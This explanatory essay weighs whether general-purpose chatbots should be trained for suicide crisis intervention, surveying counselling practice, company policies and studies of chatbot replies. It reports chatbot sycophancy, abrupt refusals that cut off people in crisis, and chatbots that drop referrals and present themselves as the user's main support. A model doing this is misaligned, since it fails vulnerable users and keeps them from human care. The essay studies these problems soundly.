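# Should General-Purpose Chatbots Be Trained to Perform Crisis Intervention?

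## What crisis intervention is, and what chatbots do now when a user is in danger

General-purpose chatbots are conversational AI systems that companies sell for any use, from homework to computer code. The best known are ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google). Their makers did not design them as mental-health services, but a great many people use them that way, some while thinking of suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes them as the default form of AI therapy for many people in crisis.

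Crisis intervention is short, immediate help that lowers a person's acute danger and distress and connects them to further care. Therapy, by contrast, works on the causes of distress over weeks or months. The dispute is about how much of a crisis counsellor's work AI companies should train their general-purpose chatbots to do. A chatbot could recognise the danger and simply give the number of a crisis line. It could stay in the conversation and help the person reach somebody. Or it could do the counsellor's job itself, including judging how urgent the case is.

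### What a crisis counsellor does

Crisis intervention starts with noticing that someone may be at risk. Some people say outright that they want to die, but many only hint at it. Saltz and Leibowicz point to the interpersonal theory of suicide, which holds that people can come to want to die when they feel both cut off from others and a burden to them. A remark about being a burden therefore deserves attention even if the person never mentions suicide. A recent loss, legal trouble, isolation and access to dangerous means also matter, but past suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable signs of future risk.

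Next the counsellor asks, in plain words, whether the person is thinking of suicide. *Does Asking About Suicide and Related Behaviours Induce Suicidal Ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking led to a significant rise in suicidal thoughts, though beginners often fear that the question will give someone the idea.

If the answer is yes, the counsellor has to judge urgency. A common tool for this is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS, which lets different services describe severity in the same terms. The questions in its short form rise in severity, from whether the person has wished to be dead to whether they have had actual thoughts of killing themselves, considered how, had some intention of acting, and worked out a plan they intend to carry out. A final question covers past behaviour, including preparations and attempts. Suicidal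 ideation, the clinical term for thoughts of suicide, covers everything from the passive wish to the plan with intent, and the right response differs a great deal between those two extremes. People also move between these levels, sometimes within one conversation.

While asking these questions, the counsellor also tries to ease the person's distress by slowing the conversation and acknowledging their pain. The counsellor may also suggest a grounding exercise, which turns the person's attention to things they can see, hear and touch in the room. A counsellor can acknowledge pain without agreeing with everything the person says. For example, a skilled clinician will accept that someone feels like a burden, then gently ask what evidence they have that they are one. Saltz and Leibowicz contrast this with the sycophancy of chatbots, which tend to agree with or please users at the expense of truth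 or safety.

Once the person is calmer, the two of them can write a safety plan. It lists the warning signs of a coming crisis, ways to cope alone, people to contact, and steps to put dangerous means out of reach. Telling the person to call 988, the US crisis line, does not give them such a plan.

The next step is the handover. In a warm handoff, the first helper puts the person directly in touch with the next one, for instance by staying on the line until a clinic picks up. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals. The last step is follow-up, in which somebody calls back after a day or a few days to ask how the person is doing and whether the appointment happened.

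### Who does this work

Psychiatrists, psychologists and nurses do all of this, but so do people with no clinical licence. Crisis lines depend heavily on volunteers. Crisis Text Line, a US text-message service, has described its volunteer course as about 30 hours long. Many telephone lines use a two-day workshop, ASIST (Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training). Gatekeepers, such as teachers or sports coaches, get less training than the volunteers. They learn to notice suicide risk, ask about it and connect the person to help. The best-known gatekeeper programme, QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), takes one to two hours.

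A layperson can learn the opening steps in an afternoon, so the idea of a chatbot in this role is more plausible than it first sounds. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted asked whether chatbots might serve as gatekeepers, who ask questions and direct people to care, rather than as emergency services. But the comparison somewhat overstates what a chatbot can do. A volunteer on a crisis line works with a supervisor who can step in, and the line can send emergency services if someone's life is at immediate risk. A gatekeeper is usually in the same building as the person and can walk them to a counsellor's office.

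Some people avoid crisis lines because the lines can send help, which they fear could mean the police or involuntary admission to hospital. Saltz and Leibowicz heard about this fear from people who have been suicidal. People who avoid crisis lines for this reason may be willing to confide only in a chatbot.

### How well human crisis intervention works

The evidence for crisis hotlines is encouraging but weaker than the field's confidence might suggest. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US centres at the start and end of their calls. Suicidal feelings fell significantly during the call. Among the 380 callers whom the researchers reached again, hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling in the following weeks. But the study had no comparison group, and people tend to call at their worst moment, so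 some would have felt better an hour later without the call. The 705 callers whom the researchers didn't reach again may also have fared differently from those they did.

A later study comes closer to isolating the effect of what counsellors do. *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013) used a randomised roll-out of the training (ASIST) across 17 crisis centres and monitored 1,507 calls. Callers who reached an ASIST-trained counsellor were more likely to end the call less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful. The trained counsellors did not assess risk more thoroughly than the others. The better outcomes were associated with other things, such as exploring the caller's reasons for living and the friends or relatives who could help. If that holds up, a good part of the benefit comes from the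 conversation itself, and less comes from the formal assessment than its place in training manuals implies.

Chatbots mostly work in text, where the results look more modest. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Crisis Chat Interventions* (Gould, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people before and after online chats with human counsellors. Two-thirds of the suicidal users found the chat helpful, and just under half said they were less suicidal at the end. This study also had no comparison group.

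The main study of safety planning, *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018), followed 1,640 hospital patients of the US veterans' health service for six months. Patients at five sites made a safety plan and then received follow-up calls, while patients at four others received the usual care. In the first group, 36 of 1,186 patients (3.03 per cent) showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 24 of 454 (5.29 per cent) in the second. This is roughly one fewer patient showing suicidal behaviour for every 44 who received the plan and the calls. Patients in the first group also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental-health appointment.

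The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the hospitals may account for part of the gap. They measured suicidal behaviour rather than deaths, which are too rare to compare in a study of this size. Every patient in the first group got both the plan and the calls, so nobody can tell from these figures what a plan would achieve without a person phoning afterwards. This makes it harder to apply the result to a chatbot.

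Human helpers are bad at predicting who will die by suicide. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that prediction from the known risk factors was only slightly better than chance. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of a hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. So most people labelled "high risk" will survive, and some may be harmed by what institutions do to them because of the label, while someone labelled "low risk" may soon act on thoughts they kept to themselves. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence therefore tells clinicians, in its 2022 guideline on self-harm, not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets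 treatment. A counsellor's questions about plans and intent are still useful because they help determine what the person needs that night. But counsellors cannot reliably tell from the answers who will die by suicide, and there is no reason to expect that a chatbot asking the same questions could.

### Four levels of help

Much of the disagreement about chatbots comes from people using "crisis support" to mean different amounts of this work, which can be divided into four levels. Suppose a user writes, "I lost my job last month and honestly I think everyone would be better off without me."

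At the referral-only level, the chatbot recognises the danger, names a crisis service and does little else, leaving the user to decide whether to make contact. It might reply: "I'm sorry you're going through this. Please call or text 988, where a trained counsellor can talk with you at any hour."

In bridging support, which is close to what a gatekeeper does, the chatbot asks about the danger and stays in the conversation. It might say, "Losing your job and then feeling like a weight on everyone sounds very lonely. When you say they'd be better off without you, are you having thoughts of suicide?" Depending on the answer, it would ask whether the user is safe right now, help them calm down, and work with them on reaching a person. That could mean helping them draft a text to a sister, or explaining what happens when someone calls 988 and keeping them company until they call.

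Full crisis intervention adds structured risk assessment and a safety plan. If the user answers yes to the direct question, the chatbot might say, "Thank you for telling me. I'd like to ask a few more questions so we can work out how urgent this is. Then let's write down what you'll do, and who you'll contact, if the thoughts get stronger tonight." It would then ask increasingly serious questions from a scale like the C-SSRS, assess the risk from the answers, and build the plan with the user, including how to limit access to dangerous means. This is the job of a trained crisis counsellor, and it requires the chatbot to make a judgement on which someone's life may depend.

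Therapy, the fourth level, would take up why this user measures their worth by a job, and would go on doing so for months.

The step from the second level to the third is larger than it looks from the sample replies. A chatbot that offers bridging support can treat every disclosure as serious and encourage the user to seek human help each time. One that assesses risk has to judge some users to be in less danger than others, and it will sometimes be wrong. The dangerous error is judging a case less urgent than it is, which clinicians call under-triage.

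### What happens now when a user is in danger

What a chatbot shows a user in danger depends on decisions companies make at three layers, which Saltz and Leibowicz call model, product and policy. At the model layer, developers train the system how to reply, usually following a written specification of the behaviour they want, and test it by trying to provoke bad replies. The product layer is the app around the model, where a company can add a banner with helpline numbers that appears regardless of what the model writes. The policy layer consists of the rules on who may use the product and when a human reviews a conversation.

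Other businesses build their own products on the same models through a programming interface, or API, but those products do not automatically include the original app's safeguards, such as a banner. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026 to study how the APIs that most evaluators test differ from the apps that most people use. A model's replies are also harder to keep safe over a long conversation than in answer to a single message, which Saltz and Leibowicz say both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged.

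OpenAI has published the most detail about the replies it wants. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, has two sets of rules on the subject. The first forbids the model to encourage or enable self-harm. It applies to indirect hints as well as plain statements, and neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can switch it off. The second covers mental-health conversations generally. OpenAI (2025) asks for sympathy without judgement, rules out diagnoses and recommendations of specific treatments, and says the model should "never change or quit the conversation."

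In OpenAI's sample replies to a user who says they might kill themselves, one that opens "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" and then gives the crisis line is marked as a violation, so a bare referral falls short of the company's own standard. The approved reply acknowledges the user's pain, suggests a friend, relative or counsellor, gives numbers to call and text, and praises the courage it takes to ask for help. It asks no questions, not even whether the user is safe or has a plan. Another approved reply, to a different message, ends with an offer to listen if the user would like to talk more. Together, these replies amount to a warm referral with an offer to keep talking, which is a little short of bridging support on the levels set out above.

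OpenAI has since revised the document, adding principles for users under 18 in December 2025 and publishing a reorganised edition on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new text as a guide for judgement in situations that instructions do not explicitly address, based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Those norms could conflict when a user is suicidal, because crisis counsellors are expected to ask about suicide and stay with the person, while the licensed professions expect outsiders not to practise. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar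 to the previous version in philosophy and in practice. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to notice danger that builds up gradually, according to its post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). The post introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes the notes and the system keeps them for a limited time, so that ChatGPT can interpret an ordinary-looking request in a new conversation in light of what came before. In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 per cent across several conversations. The post gives no starting rates, and "safe" means the response OpenAI intended, so the figures show progress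 towards the company's own standard but not how often the model still misses it.

Anthropic relies more visibly on product features. In its published protocol on suicide and self-harm, it says it trains Claude to approach such conversations with care, but does not intend Claude to provide diagnoses, therapy or treatment recommendations. A small AI model called a classifier scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide. Anthropic explained in December 2025 that when the classifier finds either, a banner on Claude.ai offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or resources for the user's country. These are supplied by ThroughLine, a company that maintains a verified network of helplines. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts set up to look like teenagers'. It found that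 Claude offered a way to call or text 988 directly from the platform and did not let testers change the subject.

More recently, Anthropic has told users that its crisis messages may also include a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments when thoughts of suicide come up. Safety planning is part of full crisis intervention, so Anthropic has added one piece of that level to its product while saying that it does not provide therapy. Anthropic describes the plan as one the user makes. The hospital study cannot show whether a plan filled in alone has the same effect as one made with a nurse.

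The remaining companies have published less. Saltz and Leibowicz compared public policies as of February 2026 and found that Google had Gemini redirect users to crisis resources, without continuing the conversation, when a message showed a high probability of suicide or self-harm. Meta's policies were mainly for outside developers, to whom it offers Llama Guard, an optional filter that can detect and block content encouraging self-harm. DRG News (2025) reported that, on its own apps, Meta was blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers and directing them to expert resources instead. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, prohibited promoting harm to the user's own life and shared crisis resources, though reportedly not consistently.

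The last column of the table places each written policy on the levels described above. Actual replies may differ.

| Company | What it asks of the model | What the product adds | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sympathise, stay in the conversation, point to trusted people and crisis lines (October 2025 wording) | Safety summaries across conversations (May 2026) | Between referral only and bridging support |
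| Anthropic | Respond with care; no diagnosis, therapy or treatment advice | Classifier, banner with helplines, digital safety plan | Between referral only and bridging support, with one tool from full crisis intervention |
| Google | Redirect to crisis resources without continuing (February 2026) | Filter for dangerous content | Referral only |
| Meta | With teenagers, decline the subject and point to expert resources (September 2025) | Filter and banners that outside developers may switch on | Referral only, for teenagers |
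| xAI | Do not promote or facilitate harm to the user's life (policy of January 2025) | Crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent | Referral only at most |

Similar questions can therefore get very different answers. Among the replies that Saltz and Leibowicz collected, one listed several crisis services and encouraged the user to talk to a friend, a doctor or a spiritual leader. Another was a one-sentence refusal followed by a web address. According to the primer, a system that ends the conversation and displays a number does not necessarily give adequate support by clinical standards, and cutting someone off in a crisis may itself do harm. Partnership on AI has AI companies as partners and held the accompanying workshop at OpenAI's offices, so this criticism of the industry's most common safeguard comes from an organisation with ties to the industry. The workshop, in March 2026, brought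 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together with mental-health organisations and people who had lived through suicidal crises. Partnership on AI asked them, among other things, whether chatbots should proactively continue conversations with users in crisis.

All these systems differ most from a crisis line in how they hand users over to human help. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed a suicidal user directly to a human helper or alerted the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might report threats against other people but was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Its Trusted Contact feature can alert someone the user has chosen in advance, but otherwise users have to contact help themselves.

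## The case for training chatbots to give crisis support

People in crisis are already talking to chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's active users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of roughly 800 million weekly users for that period, so OpenAI's estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week. ChatGPT gives all of them some reply, whatever OpenAI says the product is for.

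Many people who turn to chatbots in a crisis have no other help they are willing to use. Saltz and Leibowicz cite estimates that more than half of people with mental-health conditions never seek treatment. Crisis lines are free and open all night, yet 28 of the 53 people whom Ajmani and colleagues surveyed about using AI in a crisis had never tried one. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help, which psychologists call help negation. Nepal, Heo and colleagues conclude in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) that a chatbot should expect a suicidal user to turn down a referral, at least at first.

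Proponents also argue that a bare referral can do harm. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". A user confides in a chatbot, gets warm replies and comes to trust it. Then a safety rule triggers an abrupt switch to scripted replies. The user feels rejected just when they most need support, and may be slower to confide in a person or a chatbot again. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which the profession's ethics forbid as abandonment. But their article presents this harm as a hypothesis and illustrates it with one anonymous social-media post.

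In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental-health professionals in the United States about chatbots' refusals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Users described shame, anger and a sense of losing a friend. One professional thought a depressed person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me."

The survey ratings are much less dramatic. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated refusals 3.64 on average and professionals 4.07, both close to neutral. Tang and colleagues drew their scenarios from news stories and Reddit posts, most of them negative, which should have lowered the ratings. Some of the refusals that users recalled had nothing to do with suicide (one was about alcohol and ageing). One user who had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help later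 decided it had been right. Refusals clearly hurt some people, but the more serious claim is that they lead people to stop looking for help, and the study did not follow anyone to find out.

The last premise is that unlicensed people already learn to do this work. *The Certified QPR Pathfinder Training Program* (Quinnett, 2023) reports that QPR, a short gatekeeper course, has reached millions of people worldwide. Some gatekeepers train entirely online. *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* covers a Dutch course that more than 9,000 adults took within six months, including 1,142 relatives, friends and other informal helpers. Proponents say that if relatives and friends can learn online how to ask about suicide and help a person reach care, developers can teach a language model to do it too.

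The argument for training holds if, for people who would otherwise talk to nobody, a chatbot trained to ask questions, stay in the conversation and connect them with help does better than the same chatbot only giving a hotline number. The chatbot doesn't have to be as good as a crisis counsellor, so this argument is harder to refute than the claim that chatbots can replace crisis lines.

### What the chatbot would learn to do

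Proponents want chatbots to act like community helpers rather than clinicians. Ajmani and colleagues define a responsible AI response to a crisis as one that leaves the user better prepared to take a positive step, such as contacting another person, while calming any intention to do harm. They base this on the stages-of-change model from health psychology, in which people consider an action, then prepare for it, then take it. By this standard, a conversation can succeed even if the user doesn't call anyone that night, as long as it brings them closer to doing so.

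Suppose the user from the previous section, who has lost a job and feels like a burden, admits to thoughts of suicide and says they won't call 988. A chatbot trained as a community helper would accept the refusal and ask why. Someone who fears a visit from the police needs a different answer from someone who once waited an hour on hold.

The chatbot would then offer choices. Ni and Yang suggest two to four, such as a grounding exercise, help writing a message to someone the user trusts, or a plan for calling a helpline. One professional whom Tang and colleagues interviewed would ask which of two crisis services the user would be more likely to use, because making even a small choice reminds people that they have some control. The chatbot would also say what it cannot do and make clear that these limits come from its design and are not the user's fault.

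A chatbot could also talk with the person about what keeps them alive. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that protective factors, such as close relationships and reasons for living, work independently of risk factors, so a person with serious risks may still have strong protection. A helper can strengthen these factors without first working out how much danger the person is in.

All of this is bridging support, which mostly avoids ranking users by how much danger they are in. But even a chatbot that offers only this support has to do some triage, because someone about to act needs emergency help at once. If it treats everyone alike, it will either respond too slowly to that person or alarm the others needlessly.

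Some advocates would limit this support to adults and older adolescents. That would be hard to enforce because younger users can often misstate their age, as Saltz and Leibowicz note.

Some would also give developers a liability safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that follow guidelines agreed by regulators, clinicians and developers on what a chatbot should do in a crisis. A company that trained and tested its model accordingly could cite its compliance in its defence if a user came to harm and the family sued. Without this protection, a cautious lawyer will prefer the chatbot to give only a hotline number, because every further sentence it writes could become evidence in court. Tang and colleagues worry that regulation may add to this pressure by rewarding standard replies that are easy to defend. But if the guidelines turned out to be wrong, the law would protect companies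 that followed bad advice, and bereaved families would find it harder to get redress.

Some of the people making this case have a stake in it. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* has ten authors, five of whom work for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot. Quinnett works for the QPR Institute, which sells gatekeeper training.

### Do chatbots really withdraw?

The case assumes that chatbots back away from people in danger, and two studies are the usual evidence for this. Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, had licensed clinicians define five things that a minimally adequate reply should do:

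- name the risk explicitly
- express empathy or concern
- encourage the person to seek help
- give a specific resource, such as a helpline
- invite the person to keep talking about the problem.

Researchers sent six models single messages describing emergencies, including suicidal intent, domestic violence and psychosis, and three experts coded the replies. A score of 1 meant that a model always showed a behaviour, and 0 meant that it never did. ChatGPT scored 1 for empathy and 1 for encouraging people to seek help, but 0 for inviting them to continue the conversation. Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama also scored 0 for inviting people to continue, while Claude and Grok scored 0.83.

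The sample was small. Santos and colleagues report 30 responses per model, but their scores for individual behaviours are all multiples of one sixth, so each may be based on as few as six prompts. A single message also can't show what a model would do if the user wrote back.

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, used the same five behaviours in longer conversations with one model, OLMo-2-32b, which the Allen Institute for AI had released along with its training data. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one at a time. The participants worded each disclosure themselves and coded each reply before continuing, which produced 829 coded replies.

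Only 14 per cent of the replies invited the client to go on, and invitations became rarer as the conversation progressed. For a message disclosing past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5 per cent on the first turn to 0.8 per cent on the seventh. Meanwhile, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk, so it seems to have recognised the danger but done less to keep the person talking.

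Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal in response to risk, but their design can't quite establish that. Each turn added one risk factor, so the number of risk factors rose with the length of the conversation. The model might offer fewer invitations late in any conversation, and they didn't test equally long chats about something harmless. The two studies also share a scoring scheme and some authors, so they are not fully independent.

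Both studies tested models that are now old. Santos and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, among others, and the other study used OLMo-2-32b, which was roughly on a par with GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots using a scripted user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every referral, up to ten times. Fourteen offered to keep talking in at least 82.5 per cent of their replies after a refusal. But at least half the time, eight of the 17 stopped suggesting that the user contact anyone else once the user had refused one referral.

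The complaint that chatbots end conversations with people in crisis is therefore largely out of date, at least for these models when researchers use them through an API. But the chatbots lacked persuasion, the central skill in gatekeeper training. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173, or 2 per cent, asked what was stopping the user. The most persistent chatbots repeated the referral, while the least persistent dropped it. This arguably strengthens the case for training, but the training should teach persuasion, since most chatbots already stay in the conversation.

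### Is a chatbot enough like a gatekeeper?

A teacher trained as a gatekeeper can see that a pupil has been crying, can check the next morning whether the pupil has come to school, and can be held accountable by the school if something goes wrong. A chatbot can ordinarily do none of these things.

Proponents point out that volunteers on text lines do useful work even though they, like chatbots, can't see the person they are helping. Saltz and Leibowicz note that most AI systems also lack the person's history of suicide attempts, but crisis line volunteers don't know that history either unless they ask.

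Their reply about follow-up is weaker. A chatbot with memory could ask a user whether they made the call, as one professional suggested to Tang and colleagues, but only if the user returns. In the hospital study of safety planning, staff phoned the patients, including those who might never have called back themselves. Another professional imagined a chatbot asking permission to pass the user's phone number to a service that could call them. That would be much closer to a warm handoff, but the service would need enough staff to make the calls. Participants at the Partnership on AI workshop described the warm handoff as a largely unsolved design problem.

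Quinnett writes that human gatekeepers also refer people to mental-health services that are often missing, short of staff or poorly trained in suicide risk. His solution is to teach gatekeepers to give more first aid themselves. Applied to chatbots, this understandable reasoning would lead to training them to go beyond bridging support and towards the counsellor's job.

Accountability is an even harder problem, because clinicians accept a legally enforceable duty of care and chatbots do not. An aunt who took an online course has no such duty either, as proponents can point out, but she knows the person and her mistakes affect very few people. A flaw in a popular model, by contrast, can recur in thousands of conversations before anyone notices. At present, companies answer for such flaws mainly in court, after the harm has occurred. A safe harbour would weaken that accountability, so the proposal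 needs another way to hold companies responsible, such as requiring them to publish how often their models fail.

The difference that worries me most is that a gatekeeper's job is to hand the person on, while a chatbot may try to provide the support itself. Nepal and colleagues found that the chatbots that gave up on referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). A teacher with thirty other pupils has good reason to bring in somebody else, but a chatbot's time isn't limited in that way, and its maker may profit when people keep using it. Proponents would say that this is why companies should train chatbots to hand people on, and I think they are right. But training a chatbot merely to be warm and stay in the conversation could make it a worse gatekeeper.

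### Does gatekeeper training prevent suicide?

The analogy with gatekeepers supports the case only if gatekeeper training works. *Gatekeeper Training and Minimum Standards of Competency* (Hawgood, Woodward and colleagues, 2021) reports that the training improves people's knowledge, skills and confidence in helping someone with suicidal thoughts. It also acknowledges that little research shows that the training lowers suicide rates. Quinnett co-wrote the paper, so this admission comes partly from the QPR Institute.

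The Dutch evaluation found significant gains in trainees' self-rated knowledge and confidence straight after the course. The review *Suicidology Post Graduate Curriculum* finds that the benefits of gatekeeper training tend to fade with time, and that its effect on suicidal behaviour is hard to isolate because the training is often one part of a larger prevention programme.

Hawgood and colleagues attribute the missing evidence to differences in course design, in who counts as a gatekeeper and in the populations they serve, and to the other factors that affect suicide rates. This explanation is reasonable, because suicide is rare enough that even a useful course's effect might not show up in the figures. But it would also account for the missing evidence if the courses didn't work.

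These findings are also hard to apply to chatbots because the best-documented benefits are changes in the helper, who learns the warning signs and becomes less afraid to ask about suicide. A language model can already list the warning signs and has no fear of asking. Chatbots therefore have the least need for the best-supported part of gatekeeper training, and the training's effect on the suicidal person, which is what matters here, remains mostly unmeasured. The better evidence for staying and talking comes from the randomised roll-out of ASIST on crisis lines, where the helpers were counsellors supported by a service.

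Proponents can reply that a company has to train its chatbot to say something, and that nobody has shown that giving only a hotline number prevents suicide either. Nepal and colleagues note that when people searching online about suicide see a crisis line's details, only a minority call. Proponents can therefore argue that bridging support is the better of two unproven options because it still includes the referral.

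I find this persuasive as a reason to develop and test such training, but not to assume that it will help. Early evidence is discouraging for proponents who might hope that a model, unlike a person, will still retain its training after six months. Nepal and colleagues compared two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in all five the newer version stopped making referrals sooner than the one it replaced.

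## The case for limiting chatbots to recognising danger and referring

Everyone in this debate wants chatbots to point suicidal users towards human help, but chatbots don't yet do even that reliably. Nix (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that new research found chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer the user to any resource. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that these tools do not connect people at risk with the right kind of help (*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026). If so, companies should arguably get referral right before training chatbots to do anything harder.

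Recognising danger and referring is also easier to check. Anyone can test whether a chatbot notices a plain statement of suicidal intent and gives a number that works in the user's country. Testing whether it correctly judged that someone would be safe until morning requires knowing what happened to that person, which usually nobody outside the conversation knows.

### What professional bodies want

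Researchers in Poland tested 29 chatbots, most of them meant for mental-health care. In Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, one of the researchers, Wojciech Pichowicz, argues that a chatbot should tell a suicidal user directly: "I cannot help you. Call professional help immediately." A colleague, Marek Kotas, adds that it must give the correct local emergency number and escalate automatically when it detects risk.

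The American Psychological Association, in its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), calls chatbots' ability to manage a crisis "limited and unpredictable" and asks developers for rigorously tested ways of passing users to services run by people. But it does not rule out a larger role, and asks researchers to find out what AI should do in crisis care and what its absolute limits are.

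In March 2026 the College of Psychiatrists of Ireland, the Irish Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy and the Psychological Society of Ireland, which together represent 14,300 mental-health professionals, called for a legal ban on AI therapy. Their joint position, *Legislation Required to Prohibit Artificial Intelligence (AI) Therapy*, still accepts that AI can give people information and direct them to services. The proposed ban is aimed at therapy, so it has little bearing on whether a chatbot should spend twenty minutes helping someone phone a crisis line.

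Other bodies object mainly to general-purpose products. The American Medical Association told Congress in April 2026 that "well-designed, purpose-built" tools could help patients who struggle to get care, but that the lack of safety protocols poses serious risks, according to Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *AMA urges safeguards for AI mental health tools* (2026). The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Online Safety, AI and Suicide Prevention at WHA79* (2026) reports a similar distinction from an event the association coordinated at the World Health Assembly. It also lists, among the priorities that emerged, a properly resourced handover to a trained person "rather than a disclaimer or a list of hotlines." Pichowicz's script, a disclaimer followed by a referral, would fall short of that.

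Some of these critics have their own interests at stake. Licensed professionals may lose work to chatbots, and several of the charities quoted below run crisis services that chatbots could replace or overload with referrals.

### Sounding competent

People judge a helper partly by how they talk. This works fairly well with humans, since someone who speaks calmly and precisely about suicide has probably had some training. But a language model can produce the same tone even if its judgement is poor. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026), a briefing from the British suicide-prevention charity, warns of an illusion of empathy without genuine understanding or accountability. A contributor to the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy calls it "the illusion of care" in *When AI starts sounding like a therapist*.

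Chatbots can seem more capable of helping than they are. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* cites experiments in which people rated chatbots as more empathetic than human clinicians. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a warning from Common Sense Media about automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output. Teenagers who find a chatbot reliable for homework may assume it is just as reliable about mental health.

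Chatbots seem to make a similar mistake. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which chatbots rated possible replies to a suicidal person. The chatbots consistently overrated replies that sounded warm or validating, even when suicide experts considered them clinically inappropriate. Zuromski and colleagues, who all work for Crisis Text Line, caution that rating replies is a different task from writing them. But if companies use language models to score one another's replies during training, this bias could teach a chatbot to sound kind at the expense of being useful.

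The best reply is that training can make chatbots as competent as they sound. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, concludes that safe performance depends mainly on whether developers designed the chatbot for a clinical purpose, and much less on the underlying technology. A competent chatbot would not mislead anyone by sounding competent, so better performance would remove this objection, as long as someone outside the company had measured it.

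Some critics object in principle to chatbots providing crisis support, however well they perform. *Is ChatGPT Helpful When You're Having Suicidal Thoughts?*, published by Quebec's online suicide-prevention service, suicide.ca, argues that AI tools cannot provide meaningful emotional support because they do not understand human suffering. This objection is more persuasive about therapy, where the relationship is a large part of the treatment, than about helping someone stay safe for an hour and reach another person. Researchers can test whether a chatbot can provide that short-term help without settling what it understands.

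### Displacing human help

A chatbot that listens well could leave someone feeling better but no closer to telling another person. Zuromski and colleagues worry that people under 18 will mistake a chatbot's empathy for adequate help and put off talking to a parent or a professional while their symptoms worsen. Evaluators usually count empathy in a chatbot's favour, so companies could improve their chatbots' scores while making this problem worse.

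There is little direct evidence that chatbots keep people out of care. Wysa, which sells a mental-health chatbot, reports in *American Psychological Association warns against AI therapy* (2026) on a survey in which 77 per cent of psychologists said patients had used AI for support or a related purpose. But these patients were already seeing a psychologist, so the figure can't show that effect.

An Irish messaging service for young people reported that more of them were arriving on a chatbot's recommendation, and in greater distress, so that calming them took longer (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). They may have spent too long talking to the chatbot first, or the chatbots may have been referring very distressed people who would otherwise never have contacted a helpline, which would be a success. Zuromski and colleagues found no study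 that had followed young users over time to see whether chatbots change how they seek help.

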